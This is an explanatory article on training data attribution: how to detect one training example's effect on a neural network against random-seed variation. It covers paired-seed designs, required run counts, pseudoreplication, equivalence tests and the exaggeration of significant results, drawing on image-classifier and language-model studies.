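# Detecting One Training Example's Effect Against Random-Seed Variation

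## What is being compared: one example, two datasets and many possible models

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, and training sets those values from data. The field of training data attribution studies how particular pieces of that data shaped the finished network. The smallest piece it considers is a single training example, such as one photograph, sentence or document among thousands or billions. In principle, a researcher can find out what effect an example had by training the network once with it and once without it, then comparing the results.

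The two networks would usually differ even if trained on the same data, because training also depends on random choices. In *An Empirical Study on the Intrinsic Privacy of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Hyland and Tople (2019) trained small models on four datasets and found that changing the random choices almost always moved the final weights further than replacing one training example did. A difference between a network that saw an example and one that did not is therefore weak evidence of the example's effect until someone has measured how large a difference chance alone produces.

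Several questions in this field sound alike but need different evidence. A researcher may ask whether one particular example changed the outcome of training. A researcher may also ask whether examples of a certain kind, such as encyclopedia articles that appear once in the data, have an effect on average. That question can be answered by pooling thousands of examples whose individual effects are too small to detect. In membership inference, the researcher starts with a finished model and tries to determine whether a given example was in its training data.

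### Training runs, seeds and hardware

Training starts from random weights. The program takes a group of examples (a batch) and computes the loss, a number that is high when the network predicts those examples badly. It then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with the next batch. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch.

Computers generate random numbers with a formula that starts from a chosen number, the seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) lists what these numbers determine: the initial weights, the order of the shuffled examples, data augmentation (random changes to each example, such as cropping or mirroring a photograph), and techniques such as dropout, which disables random parts of the network during training. Each of these can have its own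 seed. The experiments in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) used separate seeds for initial weights, data order and augmentation, and varied one while holding the other two constant. With all three held constant, every repeated run produced the same network. Seed noise, usually written σ, is the standard deviation of a measured output across runs that use the same data and recipe but different seeds.

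Exact repetition also depends on the hardware. Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. If a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most training, splits long sums across thousands of parallel lanes. In some operations, the lanes add their shares to the total in whatever order they finish, as *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes. *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for the widely used training library PyTorch, warns that identical seeds do not guarantee identical results across platforms or software versions. By default, several of the library's fast implementations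 of attention, a core operation in language models, compute their gradients nondeterministically.

The disturbance starts out tiny. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* reports a difference of 0.003% in the output of one operation. But each training step builds on the weights from the previous step, so the disturbance can eventually change the model's predictions. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) found that networks still disagreed on some inputs after the experimenters had removed every source of randomness they could control, while on an ordinary processor (CPU) the disagreement fell to zero. Setting a seed doesn't control this kind of randomness. A researcher can only switch it off, which reduces speed by about 15% for the GPU library tested in 2021.

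That switch makes results repeatable on one machine but doesn't guarantee that different machines will agree. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, point out that a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU draw three different random sequences from the same seed. They had to rewrite the basic operations of training to get identical bits on all three. This matters when a researcher compares a new run with someone else's. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated a 50-billion-token training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, with thousands of documents inserted. They compared the result with the institute's own run from the same seed, and could not separate the hardware's effect from that of the inserted documents.

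### Inserting, removing and replacing

Two datasets can differ by one example in more than one way, and the choice affects what else changes. Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 examples and the program uses batches of 100, so an epoch takes ten steps. If the researcher inserts one more example, the program either takes an eleventh step on a single example or drops one example each epoch. The shuffle also changes, because a program will generally put 1,001 items in a different order from 1,000 items, even from the same seed. Almost every batch then differs between the two runs, although the researcher kept the seed fixed to prevent such differences.

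The same problem arises in language-model training through packing. Donaghy and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which the program joins documents into one stream of tokens (words or pieces of words) and cuts it into windows of fixed length, 4,097 tokens in their case. Inserting a 500-token document near the start changes where every later window begins and ends in the text.

Replacement avoids both difficulties. Hyland and Tople built each dataset by replacing the example they wanted to leave out with a copy of one standard example. Under a shared seed, the batches from two such datasets differ only at the replaced positions. Banaei and colleagues similarly inserted each document in place of a whole number of 4,096-token chunks, filled any leftover space with some of the displaced text, and kept all other chunks unchanged and in the same order. Two runs form a same-seed pair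 if they share a seed and all their data except the inserted, removed or replaced example.

Replacing example z with example x measures the effect of having x instead of z, so an unusual z can produce a difference that has little to do with x. For this reason, privacy researchers distinguish replacement from removal or addition. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) counts one replacement as one removal plus one addition. It also describes a compromise called zero-out, in which a blank record takes the example's place. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (2024) explains the blank as a "ghost" record that contributes nothing to the computation, so the dataset stays the same size without gaining new content.

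Plain removal can come close to this if the researcher controls the batches directly. *LoRIF* (2026) reports a test in which runs with and without a given text sequence shared the same initial weights, shuffles and division into batches. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) removed 60,000 sentences at a time from the training data of a small language model and retrained it from the same initial weights, with the remaining sentences in the same order. They also compared the two models after the same number of epochs.

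### The measured output

A trained network has millions or billions of weights, so comparing models requires a simpler quantity. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) uses the term "measurement function" for any rule that turns a trained model into a single number. The most common choice is the loss on a chosen input. For a language model, this is normally the negative log-likelihood averaged over tokens, where the log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual text. The loss is measured in nats, and a loss lower by 0.02 nats per token means that the model gives each token about 2% more probability on (geometric) average.

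A margin measures how much higher a model scores one answer than another. For an image classifier, it is often the raw score (the logit) of the correct class minus the highest score among the wrong ones. Dai and colleagues used the log-probability of a grammatical sentence minus that of a nearly identical ungrammatical one. They also reported accuracy, the share of pairs with a margin above zero, meaning the model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

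Accuracy is easier to interpret but discards information. It stays the same if an example raises a margin from 0.1 to 3, but changes if the margin moves from −0.01 to 0.01, because the answer goes from wrong to right. Small effects are easier to follow on a continuous scale. Right-or-wrong scores become more informative when averaged over many runs, because the average estimates the probability that a newly trained model will answer correctly. Feldman and Zhang (2020) define their central quantities this way in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) uses the share of tokens in a document that a model predicts correctly, which changes in much finer steps than a single right-or-wrong score.

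The researcher must also decide which input to measure the effect on. Feldman and Zhang use "memorization" for the change that a training example causes in the model's accuracy on that same example, and "influence" for the change in accuracy on some other input. The formula is the same for both, but the results can be very different. For example, a network may predict the label assigned to a mislabelled photograph only if it has trained on that photograph, even though the photograph has no visible effect on anything in the test set.

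### Four quantities called "the effect"

Even when the two datasets and the output are fixed, "the effect of the example" can mean at least four things. An invented case shows how they differ. A researcher trains an image classifier with four seeds on a dataset D, and with the same four seeds on a dataset D′ in which photograph x replaces one of the photographs in D. The output is the margin on one test photograph.

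| Seed | Margin without x | Margin with x | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | +1.3 |
| 2 | 1.2 | −0.3 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 2.6 | +1.5 |
| 4 | 0.9 | −0.4 | −1.3 |
| Average | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Each row gives the difference within one seed, f(D′, s) − f(D, s), where f(D, s) is the output after training on D with seed s. With seed 1, photograph x raised the margin by 1.3, and if training is deterministic, this figure is exact for those two networks. Ilyas and Engstrom argue that people who ask what an example did to a model often mean its effect on that specific model. This effect need not carry over to other seeds, as the second row shows, partly because the seed also determines when x comes up in training. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) changed the order of just two training images of handwritten digits and found that the estimated influence of one dropped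 sharply when it came later.

The average over seeds, written τ, is the mean of the last column, which is zero here. It describes the training procedure, not any particular network. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) calls the version of τ for removing an example the expected leave-one-out score and identifies it with the average treatment effect, which a clinical trial estimates for a drug. The mean of the differences equals the difference of the means, so τ is the same whether or not the runs share seeds. Sharing seeds can change only how precisely a given number of runs estimates τ.

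The effect of x can also be averaged over different versions of the rest of the dataset. Suppose that D contains a near-copy of x, so x adds nothing on average. If the researcher instead trains on random halves of the other data, the near-copy is missing from half of them. If x raises the margin by 0.8 when the near-copy is missing and by nothing when it is present, the average over seeds and random halves is +0.4. Feldman and Zhang adopted a quantity of this type because a single collection of models, each trained on a random subset, can then be used to estimate the effect of every example. Zhang and colleagues applied it to language models under the name counterfactual memorization, comparing IN models, whose subset contained the document, with OUT models, whose subset did not. This quantity measures something slightly different from τ, because it includes the example's effect in datasets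 that nobody intends to use.

Finally, an example can change the whole distribution of outcomes. Without x, the margins in the table run from 0.8 to 1.2, and all four networks classify the test photograph correctly. With x, the margins run from −0.4 to 2.6, and only two networks classify it correctly. Accuracy therefore falls from 100% to 50% even though the average margin is unchanged. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, found a milder version of this effect in a small curve-fitting task. Removing one training point shifted the average prediction most, but removing a different point changed the distribution most, chiefly by making the retrained models far less certain.

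A difference in distribution can matter even when the averages are equal. Panda and colleagues imagine two harmful examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1%, and removing the second raises it by 1% with probability 0.1, so the expected gain is the same. Neither example is more influential in general, because someone who will retrain once and wants a dependable gain should remove the first, while a developer who trains many models and keeps the best should remove the second.

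### Who needs the answer

Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of networks, may add an example to the training data to find out what it changes inside the network. They start by comparing the weights or internal signals of two networks trained with the same seed, one with the example and one without. To say that the example typically causes the change they find, they need more seeds. They also need placebo pairs, which are same-seed pairs that differ by a change expected to be irrelevant, because two runs can diverge after almost any disturbance.

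Machine unlearning is meant to make a trained model behave as though it had never seen certain data. The natural standard is a model retrained without that data, but retraining can produce many different models. An unlearned model that differs from one of them may still be well within their normal range, so a fair test has to compare distributions of models.

Privacy auditors also work with distributions, but they need more than an average. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much one record can change the probabilities of the possible outcomes of training. It must hold for every pair of datasets that differ by one record, so auditors look for the cases that come closest to violating it. *Beyond Membership* (2025) replaced a target record with a canary, an artificial record inserted to test whether it leaves a trace. The trained models leaked more information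 than the guarantee for adding or removing a record would suggest. The guarantee is weaker for replacing a record, so this result does not violate it, but an auditor who confused the two comparisons could easily report a violation.

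## The statistics of detecting a small effect

To separate an example's effect from chance, a researcher repeats the comparison over many seeds and averages the results. The number of seeds needed depends on how large the effect is relative to the seed noise, and on how much of that noise the two runs in a same-seed pair share.

### A model of one run's output

Let Y(d, s) be the output of a run with seed s, where d is 1 if the training data contain the example and 0 if they do not. A simple model splits this output into four parts:

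Y(d, s) = μ + τd + a(s) + e(d, s)

Here μ is the average output without the example, and τ is the example's average effect. The seed's influence has two parts: a(s), which both runs in a same-seed pair share, and e(d, s), which differs between them. Both average zero over seeds. If the total variance across seeds is σ², a(s) contributes ρσ² and e(d, s) contributes (1 − ρ)σ², so ρ is the correlation between the two runs in a pair.

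Even on fully deterministic hardware, the remainder includes both the drift that almost any disturbance can cause and any part of the example's effect that changes from seed to seed. Placebo pairs help to tell the two apart.

Suppose the researcher trains two groups of n runs, called arms, one with the example and one without it. Every run uses a different seed. Each arm's average has variance σ²/n, and the variances of independent averages add, so the difference between the two averages has variance 2σ²/n.

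With n same-seed pairs, the researcher subtracts within each pair, which cancels μ and a(s) and leaves τ + e(1, s) − e(0, s). This difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), and the average over n pairs has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n. The square root of either variance is the standard error (SE), the typical distance between the estimate and the true τ.

*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) gives a more general formula for the variance, (σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀)/n, which allows the two arms to have different standard deviations, σ₁ and σ₀. When the standard deviations are equal, r paired runs are as informative as r/(1 − ρ) independent ones, so 20 paired runs at ρ = 0.9 match 200 independent runs. Pairing has no effect on the variance if ρ is zero and increases it if ρ is negative.

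*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay et al., 2021) recommends pairing whenever there is doubt. Its appendix overstates the benefit because it adds the two standard deviations to get the spread of an unpaired difference. Variances add, so the correct spread for two arms that each have standard deviation σ is 1.41σ, not 2σ. Pairing is still reasonable for a change as small as one example if the correlation ρ between paired runs is positive, which must be measured.

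### How many runs

A test at the two-sided 5% level counts an estimate as significant if it lies more than 1.96 SE from zero. When τ is zero, this happens in 5% of experiments. When τ is not zero, the estimates scatter around τ in a bell curve, and 80% of them lie above a point 0.84 SE below τ. For a power of 80%, τ must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 SE. Squaring this gives τ² = 7.85 SE², and substituting the two variances gives the sample sizes:

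- independent runs: n ≈ 15.7(σ/τ)² per arm
- same-seed pairs: n ≈ 15.7(1 − ρ)(σ/τ)² pairs

If an example shifts the output by a tenth of the seed noise (τ = 0.1σ), the researcher needs 1,570 independent runs per arm, or 3,140 in total. With ρ = 0.9, 157 pairs (314 runs) are enough. The table gives total runs over both arms.

| τ/σ | Independent (ρ = 0) | Pairs, ρ = 0.5 | Pairs, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
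| 1 | 32 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 126 | 64 | 14 |
| 0.2 | 786 | 394 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 3,140 | 1,570 | 314 |
| 0.05 | 12,560 | 6,280 | 1,256 |
| 0.01 | about 314,000 | about 157,000 | about 31,400 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. An output with half the seed noise and the same τ needs a quarter as many runs.

Verifying even a change to a whole training recipe can take many runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies the independent-runs formula to reinforcement learning for language models, where accuracy varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.05. Detecting an improvement of five percentage points takes 16 seeds per arm, and detecting an improvement of two points takes about 99. A single training example will usually have a much smaller effect than a new recipe.

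These formulas treat σ as known, but in practice the researcher estimates it from the same runs, and with few runs the estimate is poor. Student's t-distribution accounts for this by raising the threshold from 1.96 to 2.26 with ten pairs, 2.78 with five and 4.30 with three. To keep 80% power, the researcher needs about one more run per arm in an independent design, or two more pairs in a paired one. In the top row of the table, the totals rise from 32, 16 and 4 to 34, 20 and 8. For the larger designs, the correction is negligible.

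Machine learning experiments often use three seeds, and *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) proposes a protocol for three paired differences. With three pairs, the average difference is significant in a t-test only if it exceeds 2.5 times the standard deviation of the differences. If σ is the standard deviation across seeds and the paired results have a correlation of ρ = 0.9, this threshold is about 1.1σ, far more than most single examples could plausibly produce.

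The formulas require a value for the noise, which usually comes from a small pilot experiment. For a paired design, the pilot must consist of pairs, because the formula uses s, the standard deviation of the within-pair differences. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, gives the paired formula as n ≈ 8(s/τ)² and suggests a pilot of about ten seeds. Here τ should be the smallest effect worth detecting, because the pilot's estimate of the effect is too noisy to use.

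Small pilots tend to make the main experiment too small. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, consider a pilot of five runs that underestimates the standard deviation by 40%, a large but realistic error. A researcher relying on that estimate would plan 7 runs per arm when 17 are needed. Colas et al. recommend at least 20 pilot runs.

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, tested the whole procedure on a public collection of 1,000 small image classifiers that differ only in their seed. They drew a pilot of five runs per arm, used it to calculate how many runs the main experiment needed, and then drew fresh runs for that experiment. Two-thirds of the pilots led to too few runs, and the experiments succeeded 60% to 66% of the time instead of the intended 80%. One reason was that a minority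 of seeds trained unusually badly, and ten pilot runs included none of the worst 5% of seeds in 60% of cases. Using a cautious upper estimate of the variance raised the success rate to 78–80% but required about 50% more runs.

### What counts as one observation

In all these formulas, n is the number of training runs or pairs. A researcher can easily collect far more measurements than that by testing each model on 10,000 prompts or at 50 checkpoints saved during training. Krishnamachari describes the mistake of counting such measurements as independent observations, which is called pseudoreplication. For example, a million data packets from one simulation of a communication network are one experimental unit observed a million times.

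In this model, extra prompts cannot replace extra runs. All prompts given to one network share that network's a(s) and e(d, s), so averaging over more prompts only measures the same network more precisely. Suppose the seed alone moves a network's true accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the researcher scores each network on a fresh random set of prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.5 per prompt. The standard deviation of scores between runs is then 0.025 with 1,000 prompts and 0.020 with 100,000, and adding more prompts cannot bring it below 0.02.

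In simulations, Knopov and Shvai calculated 95% confidence intervals (ranges that should contain the true difference in 95% of experiments) by resampling only the test items. When seed noise was large, these intervals contained the true difference only about 53% of the time. Adding runs didn't help, because it narrowed the intervals without accounting for the seed. *Phantom Gains* (2026) gives an example from language models that train on their own answers. For one measure of how training changed the answers, resampling the test problems gave a range of 0.46 to 0.79, while three training seeds gave values from 0.55 to 1.53.

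The opposite error is to overestimate the noise by adding a separate allowance for the choice of test items. Runs are normally evaluated on the same fixed test set, so the spread between them already includes all the noise that matters for that test set. For one sentiment benchmark, Knopov and Shvai calculated that this mistake would raise the requirement from 5 runs per arm to 20. The 25 language models they examined agreed on most items, and all 25 classified the same 82% of items correctly.

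Checkpoints from one run share their initial weights, their data order and most of their training history. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore averages repeated measurements within each training run before calculating uncertainty. The same rule works here, with the standard error calculated from one number per run or one difference per pair of runs.

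Prompts can be the right unit for the narrower question of whether two particular trained networks differ on prompts of some kind. A random sample of such prompts gives a valid answer, but it doesn't show whether the example would have caused a similar difference under another seed.

Different seeds are also not fully independent if the researcher holds some random choices constant in every run. If all pairs use the same data order and only the initial weights change, more pairs give an increasingly precise estimate of the example's effect under that order. This effect may differ from τ because an example's position in training affects its influence. Bouthillier and colleagues measured a similar problem when estimating the average performance of a training procedure. In their tests, 100 runs that varied only the initial weights gave an estimate no better than about two runs in which everything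 varied, including the data split and the tuning of settings such as the learning rate.

### Choosing a test

Welch's t-test is the usual choice for independent runs. It divides the difference between the two averages by √(s₁²/n + s₀²/n), where s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations in the two arms, and compares the result with a t-distribution. The older Student's t-test assumes both arms have the same spread. Inserting an example can violate this assumption by making outcomes vary more, as photograph x did in the invented table, where the standard deviation of the margin rose from 0.2 to 1.6.

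For same-seed pairs, the paired t-test divides the average within-pair difference by its standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of pairs. Welch's test omits the correlation ρ between the two runs in a pair. Applying it to paired data overstates the uncertainty when ρ is positive, which makes a real effect harder to detect, and understates it when ρ is negative.

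Both tests assume that the averages roughly follow a bell curve, which is doubtful with few runs and a skewed output. A sign-flip permutation test makes a weaker assumption: if the example has no effect, a within-pair difference in one direction is as likely as an equal difference in the other. The researcher therefore calculates the average difference for every possible combination of signs. The p-value is the share of combinations whose average is at least as far from zero as the real one, which is the probability of a result at least that large if the example has no effect.

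Suppose that six pairs give differences of 0.03, 0.01, 0.04, −0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The average is 0.02, and the paired t-test gives p ≈ 0.04. Of the 64 possible combinations of signs, six give an average at least 0.02 away from zero, so the permutation test gives p = 6/64 ≈ 0.09. The result is therefore significant at the 5% level only if the researcher accepts the t-test's assumption that the differences are normally distributed. With five pairs, the permutation test cannot reach the 5% level, because its smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625.

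Another popular method, the bootstrap, estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed runs. Colas and colleagues tested it by splitting runs of a single algorithm into two random groups, so that any significant difference was a false alarm. With five runs per group and a 5% significance level, the bootstrap produced false alarms about 10% of the time, and Welch's test slightly more than 5%. They advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. Placebo pairs allow a similar check on a single-example experiment, since a sound test should give a significant result for about 5% of them.

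Bouthillier and colleagues suggest instead comparing algorithms by the probability that a run of one beats a run of the other. They call an improvement meaningful if this probability could plausibly exceed 75%, and calculate that 29 runs are enough to detect an improvement of that size reliably. For outputs that follow a bell curve, 75% corresponds to a difference of about 0.95σ. An example with τ = 0.1σ gives a probability of 53%, so the criterion suits developers choosing between algorithms better than researchers studying single examples.

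### Why a non-significant result is not evidence of no effect

An experiment with ten independent runs per arm will almost always fail to detect a true effect of 0.1σ. The standard error is 0.45σ, and the power is 5.6%, hardly more than the 5% chance of a significant result when there is no effect. The 95% confidence interval extends about 0.9σ on either side of the estimate, so an estimate near zero is consistent with effects many times larger than the real one.

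To show that an effect is negligible, a researcher must first decide what would count as negligible. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain measured on a 100-millimetre scale, where patients begin to say they feel slightly better at a difference of 9 millimetres. In an equivalence test, the researcher sets such a margin, δ, before the experiment. The null hypothesis is that the effect is at least δ in one direction or the other, whereas the usual null hypothesis is that there is no effect. The standard version uses two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against −δ and one against +δ. Both tests reject their null hypotheses exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and +δ.

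If the true effect is exactly zero, showing with 80% power that it is smaller than δ takes about 17.1(σ/δ)² runs per arm, or 17.1(1 − ρ)(σ/δ)² pairs. For δ = 0.1σ, that is about 3,430 independent runs in total, or 344 paired runs at ρ = 0.9. This is slightly more than detecting an effect of 0.1σ requires, and the number grows quickly if the true effect is not quite zero.

Knopov and Shvai applied equivalence testing to a published comparison of two training methods with two runs each. The methods differed by 0.0056 on a quality score, which was within the equivalence margin of 0.01, but the 90% confidence interval ran from −0.032 to 0.043, too wide to establish equivalence. With so few runs, the study had about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence even if the methods were identical. It would have needed about 12 runs per method if they were identical, or 42 if the true difference equaled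 the observed one.

An effect can be both real and negligible. In a comparison of two learning rates on a language benchmark, Knopov and Shvai found a difference of 0.004 with an interval from 0.003 to 0.005, which excludes zero but lies well within a margin of 0.01. Researchers set the margin by judging which differences matter in practice. If they choose it after seeing the data, they can make almost any result look equivalent. The test also compares only averages, so an example that widens the spread of outcomes without changing their average, as photograph x did, would pass with enough runs.

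### Why the effects that pass look too large

Low power also distorts the significant results. With ten independent runs per arm, an estimate must exceed 0.88σ in absolute value to be significant. If the true effect is 0.1σ, every significant estimate is at least 8.8 times as large as the true effect, ignoring sign. The table shows the consequences for several designs, with τ = 0.1σ and σ treated as known. Exaggeration is the average absolute value of the significant estimates divided by τ.

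| Design | Total runs | Power | Exaggeration | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 independent runs per arm | 20 | 5.6% | 10.5 times | 26% |
| 10 pairs, ρ = 0.9 | 20 | 11% | 3.4 times | 3.5% |
| 20 pairs, ρ = 0.9 | 40 | 17% | 2.5 times | 0.9% |
| 157 pairs, ρ = 0.9 | 314 | 80% | 1.1 times | almost none |

In the first design, a quarter of the significant results have the wrong sign. A researcher who got a significant result would report a large effect, and might well report that the example lowers an output it actually raises.

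Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure (2026), in *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses*, simulated the same problem for clinical trials. When power was 30% or less, fewer than 5% of the significant estimates with the correct sign were within 25% of the true value. They also distinguish two measures of exaggeration, one that ignores the sign of the estimates and one that counts wrong-sign estimates as negative. Ignoring the sign makes small effects look exaggerated even without a significance test. Counting wrong-sign estimates as negative lowers the first row's exaggeration from 10.5 to about 5.

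Screening many examples makes both false alarms and exaggeration worse. Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 examples with ten pairs each, at ρ = 0.9, and 100 have a real effect of 0.1σ while the rest have none. About 11 of the real effects will pass the test, along with 495 false alarms. Their estimated sizes don't help to tell them apart, because the false alarms average 0.33σ and the real effects average 0.34σ. Ranking the examples instead of testing them doesn't avoid the problem, because the highest estimate among 10,000 examples with no effect would typically be about 0.54σ.

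Two corrections are standard. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here giving 0.000005, and keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported results. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times q/m, where q is the acceptable share, and reports every result up to and including that one.

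Neither correction can make up for low power. With 157 pairs per example, an uncorrected screen would find about 80 of the 100 real effects, along with the same 495 false alarms. Benjamini–Hochberg with q = 10% would report about 18 real effects and 2 false ones, and Bonferroni about 4 real effects and usually no false ones. Restoring 80% power under Bonferroni would take about 585 pairs per example. A stricter threshold also makes the effects that pass it look more exaggerated. With ten pairs, an estimate would have to be at least 6.5 times the true effect to pass Bonferroni.

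Screens of training data are likely to produce many exaggerated estimates and wrong signs, because most examples probably have almost no effect on any given output. In simulations of published research, *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* found that exaggeration increased as real effects became rarer and power fell, and that wrong signs were more common when many effects were close to zero. Testing one example on a hundred outputs, or at ten checkpoints, is also screening. Krishnamachari advises choosing one primary measure before the experiment and reporting the others regardless of the results.

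The most direct remedy for exaggeration is to measure the selected examples again with new seeds. The first estimate was high partly because the researcher selected it for being high. The new runs were not used in that selection, so their average is an unbiased estimate of τ, as long as the researcher reports it whether or not it is significant. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* follows the same principle when it chooses the best checkpoint on one set of test items and scores it on another.

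## How far runs drift apart, and whether sharing a seed helps

The number of runs an experiment needs depends on the seed noise σ and the pair correlation ρ. The most precise measurements of σ come from small image classifiers, which need so little compute that researchers can train them thousands of times.

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Keller Jordan trained 4,000 networks for 64 epochs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The runs had different initial weights, data orders and augmentations, and their test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.160 percentage points. Another 4,000 runs varied only the initial weights. Their standard deviation was 0.158 points, which is not a statistically significant difference.

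In short runs, holding two of the three sources of randomness constant reduced the variation. After four epochs, the standard deviation was 0.45 points with all three varying and 0.38 with only the initial weights varying. In runs of 32 epochs or more, any one source produced about as much variation as all three together, so the sources did not each add a separate share of the variance.

The amount of noise also depends on the training recipe and on the test. Jordan compared the effects of discarding 80% of the training images and switching off augmentation. Both lowered average accuracy to about 87.5%, but the variance between networks was 3.5 times as high without augmentation. So a σ measured for one recipe may not hold for another, even at the same accuracy.

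### Stable averages, unstable predictions

The standard deviation of 0.16 points is an average over 10,000 images, and training can be less repeatable on a single image. In a larger set of 60,000 runs, 36.2% of the networks classified one particular test photograph correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly, so the seed largely decided the answer for each.

These variations cancel in the average because they are almost independent. If errors on the two photographs were independent, 0.362 × 0.607, or 22.0%, of the networks would get both right, and 21.8% did. If p is the share of runs that get an image wrong, and errors on n images are independent, the variance of accuracy is the sum of p(1 − p) over all images, divided by n². This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points for Jordan's 64-epoch networks, and the measured value was 0.149. On the first photograph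 alone, the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong score is √(0.362 × 0.638), or 48 percentage points, which is more than 300 times as large.

Averaging over the test set makes accuracy more stable between runs, but this does little to help detect one training example's effect, because averaging dilutes the effect too. Suppose an example raises the chance of classifying that first photograph correctly by 10 points and changes nothing else. For that photograph, σ/τ is 4.8, and the formula for independent runs gives about 360 runs per arm. For accuracy over the whole test set, the effect is 0.001 points and the noise is 0.15 points, so detecting the effect would take about 350,000 runs per arm.

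Measurements on training examples also vary from run to run. In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained 40 networks on CIFAR-10 and scored how difficult each training image was, for example by its average loss during training or by how often the network learned it and then got it wrong again. They ranked the images by their average scores over five runs, then repeated this with another five runs. Between the two rankings, the median image moved by 3% to 10% of the dataset (1,500 to 5,000 places), depending on the score. Difficult images generally varied more than easy ones, so a pilot experiment on easy inputs could badly underestimate the noise on difficult ones.

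Language models show the same contrast between averages and individual answers. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (weights). The seed changed both the initial weights and how documents were packed into training sequences. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly consistent across seeds, but agreement on individual answers, measured by Cohen's κ, was only about 0.5 by the end of training. κ is 0 when two models agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. On four-option questions with 25% agreement by chance, a κ of 0.5 would mean that two models give the same answer to about 62% of questions.

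Two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers, with accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average on at least one test. They were also the only runs with sudden jumps in training loss. In a small comparison, if a run like this falls in the arm with the inserted example, it will probably change the result much more than the example does.

### Changing a single weight

The values 0.158 and 0.160 are nearly equal, which suggests that something other than the individual sources of randomness sets the amount of variation. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Cecilia Summers and Michael Dinneen looked for the smallest change that would produce this variation. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, then repeated the run with the same random choices but with one weight moved to the next number the computer can represent, for example from −0.0066514308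 to −0.0066514313.

After one epoch, the two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 points. After three, one was at 41.3% and the other at 30.9%. Both finished at about 90%, but the networks themselves remained different. Across 100 runs that each had a different weight changed in this way, pairs of networks disagreed on 10.6% of the test images, compared with 10.7% across 100 runs in which everything varied.

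The divergence grows because each training step builds on the last. But in linear models, which have a single best solution, Summers and Dinneen found that one-bit changes never altered a prediction. Adding one hidden layer made the variation in loss at least 10,000 times as large.

Inserting a training example changes the weights by far more than one bit, so it can set off the same divergence. Jordan's experiments come close to testing this directly. Multiplying one initial weight by 1.001 made two long runs disagree roughly as much as two runs with different seeds, and changing only the first batch of data had a similar effect.

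### Early and late changes

How far two runs diverge depends strongly on when they first differ. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to a chosen point, made two copies, and slightly changed the weights of one. Both copies then finished training with the same data order and augmentation. One kind of change imitated an extra training step on a random batch, which resembles the effect of an inserted example.

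They measured divergence mainly by the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises above that of the two finished networks when their weights are blended in different proportions. A barrier near zero means the two networks lie in the same low-loss region, or basin, while a high one means training has led them to different solutions.

At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to produce a barrier. The same small changes had much less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through training, at step 125 of 25,000. Halfway through, only very large changes, about 10% of the size of the initial weights, produced any barrier. A wider, shallower network and a slower initial increase in the learning rate made early training more stable, but even together they did not remove the barriers.

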